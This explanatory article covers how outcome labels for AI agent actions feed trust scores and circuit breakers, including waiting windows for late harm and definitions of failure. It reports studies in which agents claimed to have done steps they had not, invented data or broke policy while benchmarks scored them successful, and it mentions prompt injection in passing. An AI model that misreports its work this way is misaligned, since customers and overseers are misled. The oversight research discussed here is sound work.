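# Labeling AI agent actions as failures when outcomes are late, unclear or disputed

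## How trust scores and circuit breakers use outcome labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through other software. It may look up an order, pay a refund, cancel a subscription or merge a change into a code base. From here on, an *action* is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as paying the refund but not looking up the order.

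An agent's operator has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. Several recent designs base that decision on the agent's record. After each action, an *evaluator* (an automatic check of the database, a test suite, a second language model or a person) assigns an *outcome label* of success, failure, pending (the verdict is still to come) or undetermined (the evidence cannot settle it). A *trust score* is a number computed from an agent's past labels that determines what the agent may do without approval. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops or restricts the agent once recorded failures cross a threshold. Both depend on recorded verdicts, which may be missing or wrong.

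Throughout, suppose that a customer-service agent at an online shop makes 1,000 refunds and cancellations a week. Forty of them, or 4%, are failures, such as refunding the wrong customer or canceling the wrong subscription. Customers eventually report only half of these failures, so the *reporting share*, the fraction of real failures that anyone ever reports, is 0.5. Reports arrive an average of ten days after the action.

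### The circuit breaker in ordinary software

The circuit breaker is the older of the two mechanisms. Martin Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the pattern among programmers. When one program calls another over a network and the other hangs, callers pile up waiting for a response, run out of memory or connections, and fail too. To prevent this, programmers wrap the call in a small piece of code that counts failures and blocks further calls once the count passes a set limit.

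Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes a breaker's three states. The names come from electrical wiring, so a *closed* breaker lets calls through, and it counts recent failures as it does. If too many occur within a set period, the breaker becomes *open* and starts a timer. Every call then fails immediately, without reaching the troubled service. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes *half-open* and lets through a limited number of trial calls. If they all succeed, it closes and resets the failure count to zero. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

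The default settings in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) open the breaker when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds, provided there were at least 100 calls, and keep it open for five seconds. Such short periods make sense because the outcome of a network call is clear by the time limit. The call has returned a result, an error or nothing, and the breaker can count the last two as failures.

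An agent's action seldom produces its own outcome label. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agents with older computing systems, notes that crashes and hardware errors are obvious when they occur, whereas a web service can return its code for "request handled normally" even when the content is wrong. Similarly, the shop's payment system accepts a refund in the same way whether it goes to the right customer or the wrong one.

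Late and missing reports cause the most trouble in the half-open state, when the breaker allows a few trial actions to test whether it can close. Suppose a breaker has stopped the refund agent, the timer has run out, and the agent makes ten trial refunds. Customers will report half of any bad refunds, and the reports will take about ten days to arrive. A breaker that counts silence as success will close within minutes, when the trial has shown only that the payment system was running.

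Designers have put breakers in several places around agents. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a breaker around each tool that an agent uses. This matches the classical setting, since a tool is either up or down. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for whole markets of interacting agents, with responses that range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Outcome labels matter for a breaker around the agent itself, which Microsoft's draft specification *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) defines. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running.) Its counter rises by one with each failure and falls by one with each success, but never goes below zero. The breaker opens when the counter reaches five. The specification names a half-open state but gives it no function,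 and a person has to close the breaker by hand.

Even with perfect labels, that rule catches a sudden jump in failures but almost never catches a steady, low failure rate. If the refund agent fails at random on 4% of its actions and every failure is recorded at once, the counter almost always returns to zero before the next failure. It takes about nine million actions on average to reach five, which at 1,000 actions a week is more than 170 years. If the agent suddenly starts failing 80% of the time, the breaker trips after about eight actions.

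A rule based on the failure rate can catch the leak, but only if enough failures are recorded. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, posted by a Microsoft employee under the name mosiddi (2026), describes a system that restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. Suppose all the refund agent's failures, which make up 4% of its actions, were policy violations. The system would restrict the agent if it recorded all of them (4%) or half of them (2%), but not if it recorded only a tenth (0.4%).

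### Two published trust scores

AgentCap, which Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, presented in November, is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For every tool call it checks a policy and, if all conditions hold, issues a permission that lasts seconds. One of the conditions is a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. After a normal outcome the score becomes

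$$t' = t + r(1-t), \qquad r = 0.01,$$

and after an anomalous one

$$t' = t(1-d), \qquad d = 0.3.$$

A normal outcome raises the trust score by 1% of the gap between it and full trust, while an anomalous outcome cuts the score by 30%. Three anomalies in a row take a score of 0.80 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to write data after the second anomaly. After the third, AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions and confines it to a sandbox because its score is below 0.3. The example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 before the agent may send money.

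AgentCap recognizes two kinds of anomaly. The first is a request that its own gate refuses, which it can observe directly. The second is a call that went through and that the surrounding system labels anomalous. Suresh and Gao take this second label as given. They treat it as part of the configuration that the deployer supplies, like the policy, and write that AgentCap cannot make up for a wrong policy. This is reasonable for a paper about authorization, but it leaves the whole labeling problem to the bank or the shop. They tested 23 settings of the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds, and found that the sandbox closed after one to ten anomalies. They did not vary how often the labels were right.

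The second design, which Amazon's cloud division AWS published in August 2026, spreads its judgment over more evidence. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* computes a score from 0 to 100 over a rolling window of the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy carries 25% of the weight, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

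| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole window. That threshold is five points above the floor of the next tier, so that an agent near a boundary doesn't move back and forth between tiers. The system demotes an agent immediately if it detects an injection or if the agent's safety measure drops below its own floor, even when the agent's average is good.

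Labels from eight signals enter the AWS score right after each tool call. One signal is how often human operators reject the agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the agent's safety figure cannot exceed 70. AWS also inserts test cases with known answers into live traffic. Operators reject proposals when their approval is required, which is mostly at the lower tiers. At T4 nobody approves actions beforehand, so rejections stop providing labels just as the agent gains the power to do the most harm. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) has the same problem because it promotes an agent by the share of its outputs that needed human correction. A supervisor reviews every output at its sandbox level, but at its autonomous level a person steps in only for exceptions.

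Both designs raise trust slowly and cut it at once. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind in simulation. The rule lowers an agent's authority only when a readiness score, built from trust, stability and risk, falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval. It responded to a sudden breakdown in the same interval. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the agent kept more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals of the bad period, compared with about 10 under a rule that moves up and down by the same steps. The simulation set trust values directly and did not model labels, but late labels would produce the same kind of gradual decline. If an agent breaks on a Monday and the failure reports arrive over the following weeks, a score built on those reports falls gradually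 even though the agent's performance dropped suddenly.

Other designs leave someone else to decide how an outcome should affect trust. In Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a programming tutorial, the calling code passes in a flag for success or failure. A success raises two of the score's five components, output quality and policy compliance, while a failure lowers only output quality. When nobody examines an action and the code therefore reports it as a success, the agent also gets credit for following the rules. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets trust separately for each skill and keeps refunds above a threshold under human control whatever the agent's record. It does not otherwise specify how outcomes should change the trust level.

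### What one wrong label costs

If the evaluator marks one good action as a failure, an AgentCap agent at the starting trust score of 0.80 drops to 0.56. Each normal outcome afterwards multiplies the gap between the score and 1 by 0.99, so the agent is back at 0.80 when $0.44 \times 0.99^n$ falls to 0.20. That takes 79 normal outcomes, about half a day's work for the refund agent.

A single mistaken label may lower an agent's score more than once. The bank policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, so at 0.56 the gate will refuse the agent's next attempt to send money. AgentCap counts a refusal as an anomaly. If both rules apply as written, an agent that keeps doing its job after one mistaken label drops to 0.392 at the next payment request and 0.274 at the one after, and is then sandboxed even though it did nothing wrong.

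Errors in the other direction show up in the long-run average. Let $p$ be the labeled failure rate, the share of actions that the record marks as failures, and suppose that these fall at random. If trust is now $t$, its expected value after one more action is

$$(1-p)\,[\,t + r(1-t)\,] + p\,t(1-d).$$

Trust has settled when this equals $t$, that is, when the expected gain $(1-p)\,r\,(1-t)$ equals the expected loss $p\,d\,t$. Solving for $t$ gives

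$$t^* = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{(1-p)\,r + p\,d}.$$

The formula ignores the sandbox, and it counts a failure that nobody labels as a normal outcome. For the refund agent, whose true failure rate is 4% throughout, it gives these averages:

| Share of failures labeled | Labeled failure rate $p$ | Average trust $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 0.44 |
| Half | 2% | 0.62 |
| A fifth | 0.8% | 0.81 |
| A tenth | 0.4% | 0.89 |

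The agent is the same in every row. Under the bank's policy it would on average be well short of the 0.8 needed to send money if the shop labeled every failure, and comfortably over it if the shop labeled one in ten. An operator who checks less ends up with an agent that may do more. (With every failure labeled, the sandbox would in fact close quickly. Failures spaced evenly, one every 25 actions, would swing trust between about 0.33 and 0.48, and any two that came much closer together would push it below 0.3.)

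False alarms also lower trust scores. An agent that never fails, but whose evaluator wrongly marks 1% of its actions as failures, averages 0.77 and misses the bank's threshold. To average 0.8, an agent needs a labeled failure rate below about one in 120, and few ways of judging a refund are that accurate.

The same errors affect the AWS score quite differently. AWS doesn't publish the formula for its accuracy component. If it is the percentage of actions labeled correct, then two failures in a window of 50, the refund agent's usual number, lower accuracy by four points and the total score by one. An agent with full marks elsewhere would score 99 and work at T4, the top tier. Its accuracy would have to fall below 64% to move it out of that tier without a drop in any other component. A single failure label has little effect on the score, whether the label is right or wrong, and a misdirected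 refund made with a permitted tool may not trigger the safety floor.

Late labels are a bigger problem for the AWS design. At 1,000 actions a week, its 50-action window covers a little over eight hours. Customer reports arrive after ten days on average, by which time the agent has taken about 1,400 more actions and the reported action is long out of the window. AWS gives no rule for labels that arrive this late. Unless someone adds one, customer complaints, which are the shop's best evidence about its refunds, won't affect the score.

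### Late, contested and unseen outcomes

A label can be missing or wrong for three reasons, and the remedies have little in common. The first is that some outcomes are *late*. A customer might learn from next month's bank statement that her refund never came. The refund had failed from the start, but the shop records the failure only when she writes in. With 20 reportable failures a week and an average delay of ten days, the shop has about 29 failures at any moment that customers will report but haven't yet. Waiting solves this, but it means acting on old information.

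Other outcomes are *contested*. The agent refunds half the price of a worn pair of shoes, as the shop's rules specify, and the customer insists that it promised a full refund. Everyone may agree on how much was refunded and when, but still disagree about whether the refund was a failure. Waiting won't settle that, so someone has to judge it using evidence and a standard for failure.

Some failures are *unseen*. For example, the agent sends a refund to the wrong person, who says nothing, and the customer who was owed the money never checks. Nobody reports or disputes such a failure, so someone has to look for it, for instance with an *audit*, a check of randomly chosen actions whether or not anyone complained. The refund agent adds 20 unseen failures every week. If nobody looks for them, after a year its record lists about 1,040 of them as successes, and each has slightly raised its trust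 score.

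## What counts as a failure: a bad result, a broken rule or an unmet expectation

The refund agent's 40 weekly failures are wrong results, such as money sent to the wrong customer. A shop could also count broken rules. If the agent skipped a required check on 60 other refunds that still turned out fine, its failure rate would be 4% counting only wrong results and 10% counting broken rules too. The agent's behavior is the same in both counts, so the shop has to choose a definition of failure before it can compute a trust score.

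### One refund under four definitions

Suppose a customer mails back an $80 coat. The shop's rules require its AI agent to wait until the warehouse scans the parcel before issuing a refund. The customer has also asked the agent to check with her first, because she may want a larger size instead. That afternoon the agent refunds $80 to her card without waiting for the scan or asking her. Whether the agent failed depends on the definition of failure and, for two of the four definitions below, on what is in the parcel.

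| An action is a failure if... | The coat is in the parcel | The parcel is empty |
|---|---|---|
| the end state is wrong | Success | Failure |
| the agent broke a required procedure | Failure | Failure |
| the agent did not meet the customer's reasonable expectation | Failure | Failure |
| harm followed | Success | Failure |

Here the end state is wrong and someone is harmed, but either can happen without the other. If the agent cancels the wrong one of two identical free trials, the records are wrong but nobody loses anything. A refund that is correct in every record may still harm the customer if it goes to an old joint account and the customer's former husband gets the money.

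Labelers also have to decide whose expectations count. The shop gave the agent its job, but the customer talking to it may expect a refund after 60 days when the shop allows 30. Labelers must then judge whether her expectation is "reasonable", and people will disagree about what that word covers.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems use three words for what most people call a failure. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

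In the coat example, the fault might be an instruction to pay "once the item is returned", which doesn't say whether mailing it counts. The error is the entry in the agent's working record that lists the coat as returned while it is still in the mail. If correct service means only that the right people get the right money, a failure occurs only if the parcel is empty, but if it also includes waiting for the scan, the agent failed when it paid.

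Under the 2004 definitions, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. An agent that obeys every written rule may therefore still fail.

Separating faults from failures also helps with counting. One ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions might cause 20 bad refunds in a week. An engineer has one fault to repair, while the trust score should record 20 failures.

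### When results and procedures disagree

Crossing the result with the procedure gives four cases:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure kept** | The agent waits for the scan, and the coat is there | The agent waits for the scan, but the warehouse scanned the wrong parcel |
| **Procedure broken** | The agent pays early, and the coat arrives | The agent pays early, and the parcel is empty |

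The top left and bottom right cells are easy to label. The bottom left cell contains *corrupt successes*, actions that reach the right end state by breaking a required procedure.

Corrupt successes are common in tests. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. They then looked again at the tasks that the benchmark had scored as successes. A success survived only if it passed six checks:

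- The agent's actions complied with the company's policy.
- It described that policy correctly.
- It had really done what it claimed to have done.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched what it had looked up.
- It respected the customer's stated preferences.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, judged each check after reading the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

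| Model | Shop: success rate | Shop: after the six checks | Airline: success rate | Airline: after the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. Checking procedure as well as results also moved Mistral-Large-3 from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it on the shop tasks.

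The judge rarely raised false alarms. Cao and his coauthors read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. Some false alarms came from differences in wording, such as an agent calling a ticket "forfeited" where the policy used "non-refundable". Because they read only flagged cases, they can't tell how many violations the judge missed, and the true share of cases with violations may be higher.

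The severity of these violations is less clear. In the airline cases, 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy. In most of the others, the agent misstated a policy, invented data or claimed to have taken steps it hadn't. A wrong statement about a fee can cost a customer money, but it differs from issuing a refund that the rules forbid. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test disqualifies a success for any violation, however small. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules.

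*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that automates the search for broken rules. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and extracts checkable rules, such as "make only one tool call at a time". Other model calls then compare the record of the agent's work with those rules and score it from 0 to 100. The researchers ran AgentPex on 424 records from a related benchmark, τ²-bench, and found violations that scoring by outcome alone had missed.

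One example shows how minor some of these violations are. An airline customer had seven reservations and asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. It canceled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex, which had extracted 104 rules on wording and workflow for airline tasks, gave it 85. Four times the agent used subjective or overly polite phrases, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and four times it wrote to her in the same message as a tool call. It also didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

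Only the missing confirmation matters much, because a cancellation can fail without an error message. But the confirmation step came from a plan that AgentPex had drafted for the task, and the agent lost marks for not following it even though it had never seen it. If a shop treated every such record as a failure, three in a row would put an AgentCap agent in the sandbox.

Bad results that follow a proper procedure are easier to find in software. Coding agents submit their changes as *pull requests*, which a project's maintainers review and either merge into the main code or send back. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine gave no significant gain or made matters worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was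 no evidence of a speedup. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. A reviewer's approval, which shows that a change went through the procedure, is therefore weak evidence that the change works.

### Unmet expectations

Neither the end state nor the written rules cover everything that people expect of an agent. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call the gap a *delegation failure*: an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should do the work. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and had a language model pick out the failures. Its instructions contain a test with four conditions, all of which must hold:

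1. Someone handed a task to an AI agent, and the complaint concerns the agent's own behavior.
2. The account describes a specific thing the agent did, which the author experienced or observed.
3. That behavior breached an explicit or implicit expectation about how the agent should do the work.
4. A word-for-word excerpt from the account supports the third condition.

The early refund counts as a failure because the agent itself paid it, although the customer had asked it to check with her first. The payment log shows when it paid, and her message can be quoted. The contents of the parcel don't matter, because under the instructions an action can be a failure whatever the task's outcome.

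The test was written to sort posts, and it excludes cases that a shop must count, where the model wasn't good enough at the task. If the agent miscalculates a partial refund, that may not be a delegation failure, but the customer is still short of money. However, the 23 categories that Mittal and colleagues derived include excessive flattery and asking for permission too often, which few shops would want in a trust score.

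An unmet expectation also gets labeled as a failure only if someone notices it. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure they rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Labels based on users' complaints are therefore likely to miss a larger share of severe failures than of minor ones.

The best measurements of how far expectations exceed an automatic check come from software. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects and scores an agent's code by running tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. They rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code and some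 for not solving the problem.

The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The 68% means that nearly a third of the changes that had once met a project's expectations failed to meet them on a second reading. A label based on expectations depends on who reviews the change and when, so one reviewer's verdict is a noisy label. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would.

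An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but none of these four included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

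The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study's figures no longer describe the best agents. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark published in October by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has more recent figures. Experienced maintainers wrote grading criteria for tasks from their own projects, and a solution that misses any "blocking" criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are weighted grades on difficult tasks, not the share of changes that a project would merge. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, and the new version's larger tasks and stricter criteria probably both contributed to the drop.

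Cognition also shows a way to make expectations less vague. Some of its criteria cover things the request doesn't state but a competent programmer would infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user mentions only one place. The maintainers write these criteria down before grading, so the grade doesn't depend on a reviewer's mood. Each task took its author more than 40 hours. A shop can't spend that long on a refund, but it could write one list for all its refunds, with an entry such as "if the customer asks to be consulted, consult her before paying".

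### Should luck count?

The main objection to labeling actions by their results is that results depend partly on luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky decisions, including a surgeon's choice to operate, and told them how each had turned out. Although the students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, they rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them. When the researchers asked some of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, they said no.

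A trust score measures, roughly, how willing people are to let someone else decide for them. Suppose an agent pays every refund before the scan and one parcel in 200 turns out to be empty. If the shop labels only results, the agent's AgentCap score averages 0.87, above the bank policy's 0.8. If the shop labels procedure instead, the agent is in the sandbox after three refunds.

Judging actions only by their results is less reliable when harm is rare. If skipping an identity check sends money to the wrong person one time in 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 skipped checks will produce no bad result. Labeling each broken rule as a failure reveals the problem at the first skipped check.

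Results still deserve a good deal of weight. The students knew everything relevant about the decision, so they could learn nothing more about its quality from the outcome. A shop seldom knows that much about its agent, so a refund that goes wrong is some evidence of an unnoticed flaw. Luck also evens out over many actions, and if an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, the shop can estimate the rate of common failures well, provided it learns the results.

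Procedure labels are only as good as the rules. Suppose the shop requires the agent to pay refunds to the original card, and a bank replaces thousands of its customers' cards. The agent follows the rule each time, the payments fail, and every procedure label is a success. Only the results show that the rule needs changing. A shop that labeled only procedure would also encourage its agent to follow bad rules and would lower the agent's trust score for harmless slips like those AgentPex found.

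The shop needs to label both bad results and broken procedures. For frequent, cheap mistakes, results are the better guide because they are plentiful and measure what the shop cares about. For rare, expensive mistakes, waiting for enough bad results would cost the shop too much, so it has to rely mostly on broken procedures.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by luck or because something stopped it. The early refund is a near miss if the coat arrives. It is also a near miss if an agent tries to pay $8,000 instead of $80 and the payment system blocks the payment. Avizienis and his coauthors would call many near misses errors that never became failures.

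AgentCap would lower the agent's trust if its gate blocked the $8,000 payment, even though the safeguard had worked. The early refund went through and, by luck, the coat arrived, so AgentCap would raise the agent's trust unless someone labeled the refund anomalous.

Lowering trust for every near miss also has drawbacks. If staff know that each one they log will restrict an agent they rely on, they'll log fewer. And an agent that notices and corrects its own mistake before paying has done something its operator should want. When grading forbidden sequences of steps, Sharma and colleagues' AgentPex distinguishes those that went through from those the agent attempted but corrected and those caught beforehand. A shop could similarly record each near miss with the harm that was possible, and lower trust only when the agent would have gone ahead and the possible harm was serious.

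### What to write down for each action

A single word, success or failure, can't hold all this. For the early refund, a usable record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | $80 paid to the customer's card on Tuesday |
| Result | Pending on Tuesday; good on Thursday, when the warehouse scanned the coat |
| Procedure | Broken: "scan before refund", version 12 of the rules |
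| Expectation | Not met: the customer asked the agent to check with her first |
| Actual harm | None known |
| Possible harm | $80, if the parcel had been empty |
| Evidence and evaluator | Payment log and warehouse scan, compared automatically; chat transcript, read by a language model |

The shop can then compute the outcome label from these fields with a stated rule. It might count an action as a failure if the result is bad, or if the agent broke a procedure and the possible harm was $50 or more. Under this rule, the early refund is a failure but an overly cheerful message isn't. If the shop later raises the limit to $100, it can recompute every past label without rereading the transcripts. It can use the version number to avoid judging a refund made in May by a rule introduced in June.

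The trust score and the circuit breaker can also apply different rules to the same record. A score that decides whether the agent may pay without approval should count skipped scans, even when every coat arrived. A breaker meant to stop losses quickly can use the procedure field immediately, because the payment log already shows the missing scan on Tuesday. The result field may stay pending for days, or for weeks if the only evidence will be a customer's complaint.

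## Harm that appears later: how long to wait before calling an action a success

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer on Tuesday, and nobody has complained by Friday. The payment may be correct, or it may have gone to the wrong customer and the right one hasn't checked her account yet. The shop can't leave every refund pending forever, so at some point it has to count a refund nobody has complained about as a success. The *waiting window* is how long the shop waits for harm to appear before it does this. A label based on early evidence is *provisional*, because the shop may still revise it. A label becomes *mature* once the window has closed and any dispute is over.

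### The rule for software bugs

Programmers have the same problem with bugs. In *just-in-time defect prediction*, a program learns from a project's past changes which new ones are likely to contain a bug. It needs a label for each past change, defective or clean, but a bug can take months to surface. Researchers call this delay *verification latency*. Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, handle it with a simple rule:

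1. A new change starts without a label.
2. If someone traces a bug to it before the waiting window closes, its label becomes "defective" that day.
3. If the window closes first, its label becomes "clean".
4. If someone traces a bug to it later, the label switches to "defective", and the program learns from the change a second time.

Suppose the shop uses this rule with a 30-day window, and the agent sends a refund to the wrong person on June 1. If the right customer complains on June 9, the refund counts as a failure from that day. If she complains on July 10, the refund is pending until July 1, then counts as a success until July 10, when it becomes a failure.

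An action can be labeled a failure at any time during the window, but it can't be labeled a success until the window closes. The window is still open for last week's refunds, so the only ones labeled so far are failures. A circuit breaker that divided failures by labeled actions would compute a failure rate of 100%. Counting the pending refunds as successes would make the rate too low, because some of them will still draw complaints. Statistical correction can estimate how many will, but not which ones.

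Holding failure labels back until the window closes would remove the imbalance, but it would also mean catching far fewer failures. Cabral and colleagues tested a method that held labels back in this way and also assumed that the share of defective changes stays constant. On one project, it caught 99.8% fewer defective changes than a method that learned from each bug as soon as it was found and adjusted to the current share.

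### Why 90 days?

Cabral and colleagues also measured the delay between a defective change and the discovery and repair of its bug in ten open-source projects, each with at least six years of history. The delay ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about 11.5 years. The median was 15 days in the fastest project and 416.5 days in the slowest. They describe the median as below or close to 90 days in eight of the ten projects, and they proposed a 90-day waiting window.

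That window leaves many wrong labels. The median was below 90 days in only four of the ten projects, so in the other six, more than half of the defective changes would first have counted as clean. In every project, at least a quarter would have. These figures understate the problem because they include only bugs fixed before the data ended, around the start of 2018.

Cabral and colleagues accepted so many errors because labels also become less useful with age. As a project evolves, different kinds of changes cause bugs, and a program that learns from old examples gets worse at judging new ones. Earlier research had recommended learning only from the past 90 days, so that figure reflects how fast these projects changed as well as how fast their bugs appeared. Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, later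 used 90 days for a set of 20 projects. An operator should be wary of borrowing anyone else's window, because the medians differ by a factor of 28 between projects.

Delays can also change within one project. In Camel, one of the ten, the recorded share of defective changes fell from about 40% to under 10% over the years. The software may have improved, but Cabral and colleagues point out that people may have found bugs faster in the early days. An agent's recorded failure rate could likewise fall because people take longer to find its later failures, even if the agent hasn't improved.

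### Choosing a window for refunds

Customers report 20 of the refund agent's 40 weekly failures, after ten days on average. Suppose a report that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each day, so the delays follow an exponential distribution. The share of reports that arrive after a window of $W$ days is then $e^{-W/10}$.

| Waiting window | Refunds and cancellations pending at any time | Failures reported too late, per week | All failures first labeled successes, per week |
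|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| 14 days | 2,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 days | 4,300 | 1 | 21 |
| 90 days | 12,900 | almost none | 20 |

Extending the wait from 7 days to 30 removes nine wrong labels a week. Extending it from 30 to 90 removes one more and triples the number of pending actions. Waiting doesn't reveal the 20 failures that nobody reports, so the shop would do better to look for those than to wait longer than a month.

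But the average delay alone is not enough to choose a window. Suppose 70% of complaints come the next day and the other 30% on day 31, after the monthly bank statement. The average is still ten days, but a 30-day window now catches no more failures than a 2-day one. Software bugs also surface late far more often than an exponential distribution would predict. In Camel, the median delay was 29 days. Under that distribution, three quarters of the known bugs would have surfaced within 58 days, but they took 266 days to do so. The shop should plot its own delays before it chooses a window.

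The window should also fit the action. If the agent fails to cancel a subscription, the customer may notice only when the next payment leaves her account. The window has to extend past that date, which could be a year away if the subscription is billed annually. Checking the billing system the next day would be much better.

The waiting period also can't be too long, or the labels will be out of date. If the shop replaces the language model behind its agent every two months, a 90-day window means that each model is replaced before any of its actions can be labeled a success. The agent's trust score would then describe an earlier model.

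### What happens to agents' code after the merge

The best evidence on late failures by AI agents comes from code, because a project's history records every later change. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they determined whether a later change modified or deleted it, and if so, when and why.

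Many lines of code were still unchanged when the study ended. Someone may have modified them the following week, but the researchers know only that they lasted until the end of the study. Statisticians call such observations *right-censored*. Counting these lines as permanent successes would bias the results in favor of the newest code, which has had the least time to go wrong, while dropping them would discard the evidence that they lasted as long as they did.

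A *survival curve* uses that evidence. It shows the estimated share of lines still untouched at each age. The usual estimate, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of lines modified at age $t_i$ and $n_i$ the number still untouched and under observation just before. Suppose an agent adds 100 lines, and developers modify 5 of them at an age of 10 days. Another 15 are so new that the study ends when they are 20 days old. Of the remaining 80, developers modify 8 at an age of 30 days. The estimated share that survives 30 days is $0.95 \times 0.90$, or 85.5%. Counting the 15 censored lines as survivors would give 87%, and leaving them out altogether would give 84.7%.

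Researchers often compare two groups using a *hazard ratio*. If developers modify 10 of every 10,000 untouched human-written lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means they modify 15 of every 10,000 untouched agent-written lines that day.

Xia and Miller compared agent and human lines within the same project and found no clear difference in how soon they were modified. The hazard ratio for modifications of any kind was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. In the raw counts, 75.8% of agent lines survived, against 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were newer on average, so they had less time to be modified. The raw counts also mix projects that change their code at very different speeds.

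The reasons for the changes did differ. Developers made corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, to agent lines at a 49% higher rate than to human lines (interval 5% to 112%). By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had touched 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Barnett likewise found that merged agent pull requests more often need a later fix. The gap between agent and human lines opened in the first few weeks and changed little afterwards. A fairly short window would therefore have been enough to show that agent code needed more repairs, but not how many it would need in total.

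Some warning signs were visible immediately. When Xia and Miller ran an automatic security scanner on each change, agent code had 1.51 times as many high-severity findings per line as human code. Projects that merged more changes without review also modified agent-written lines faster relative to human-written ones, with the relative rate about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges.

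### One dataset, 88 analyses

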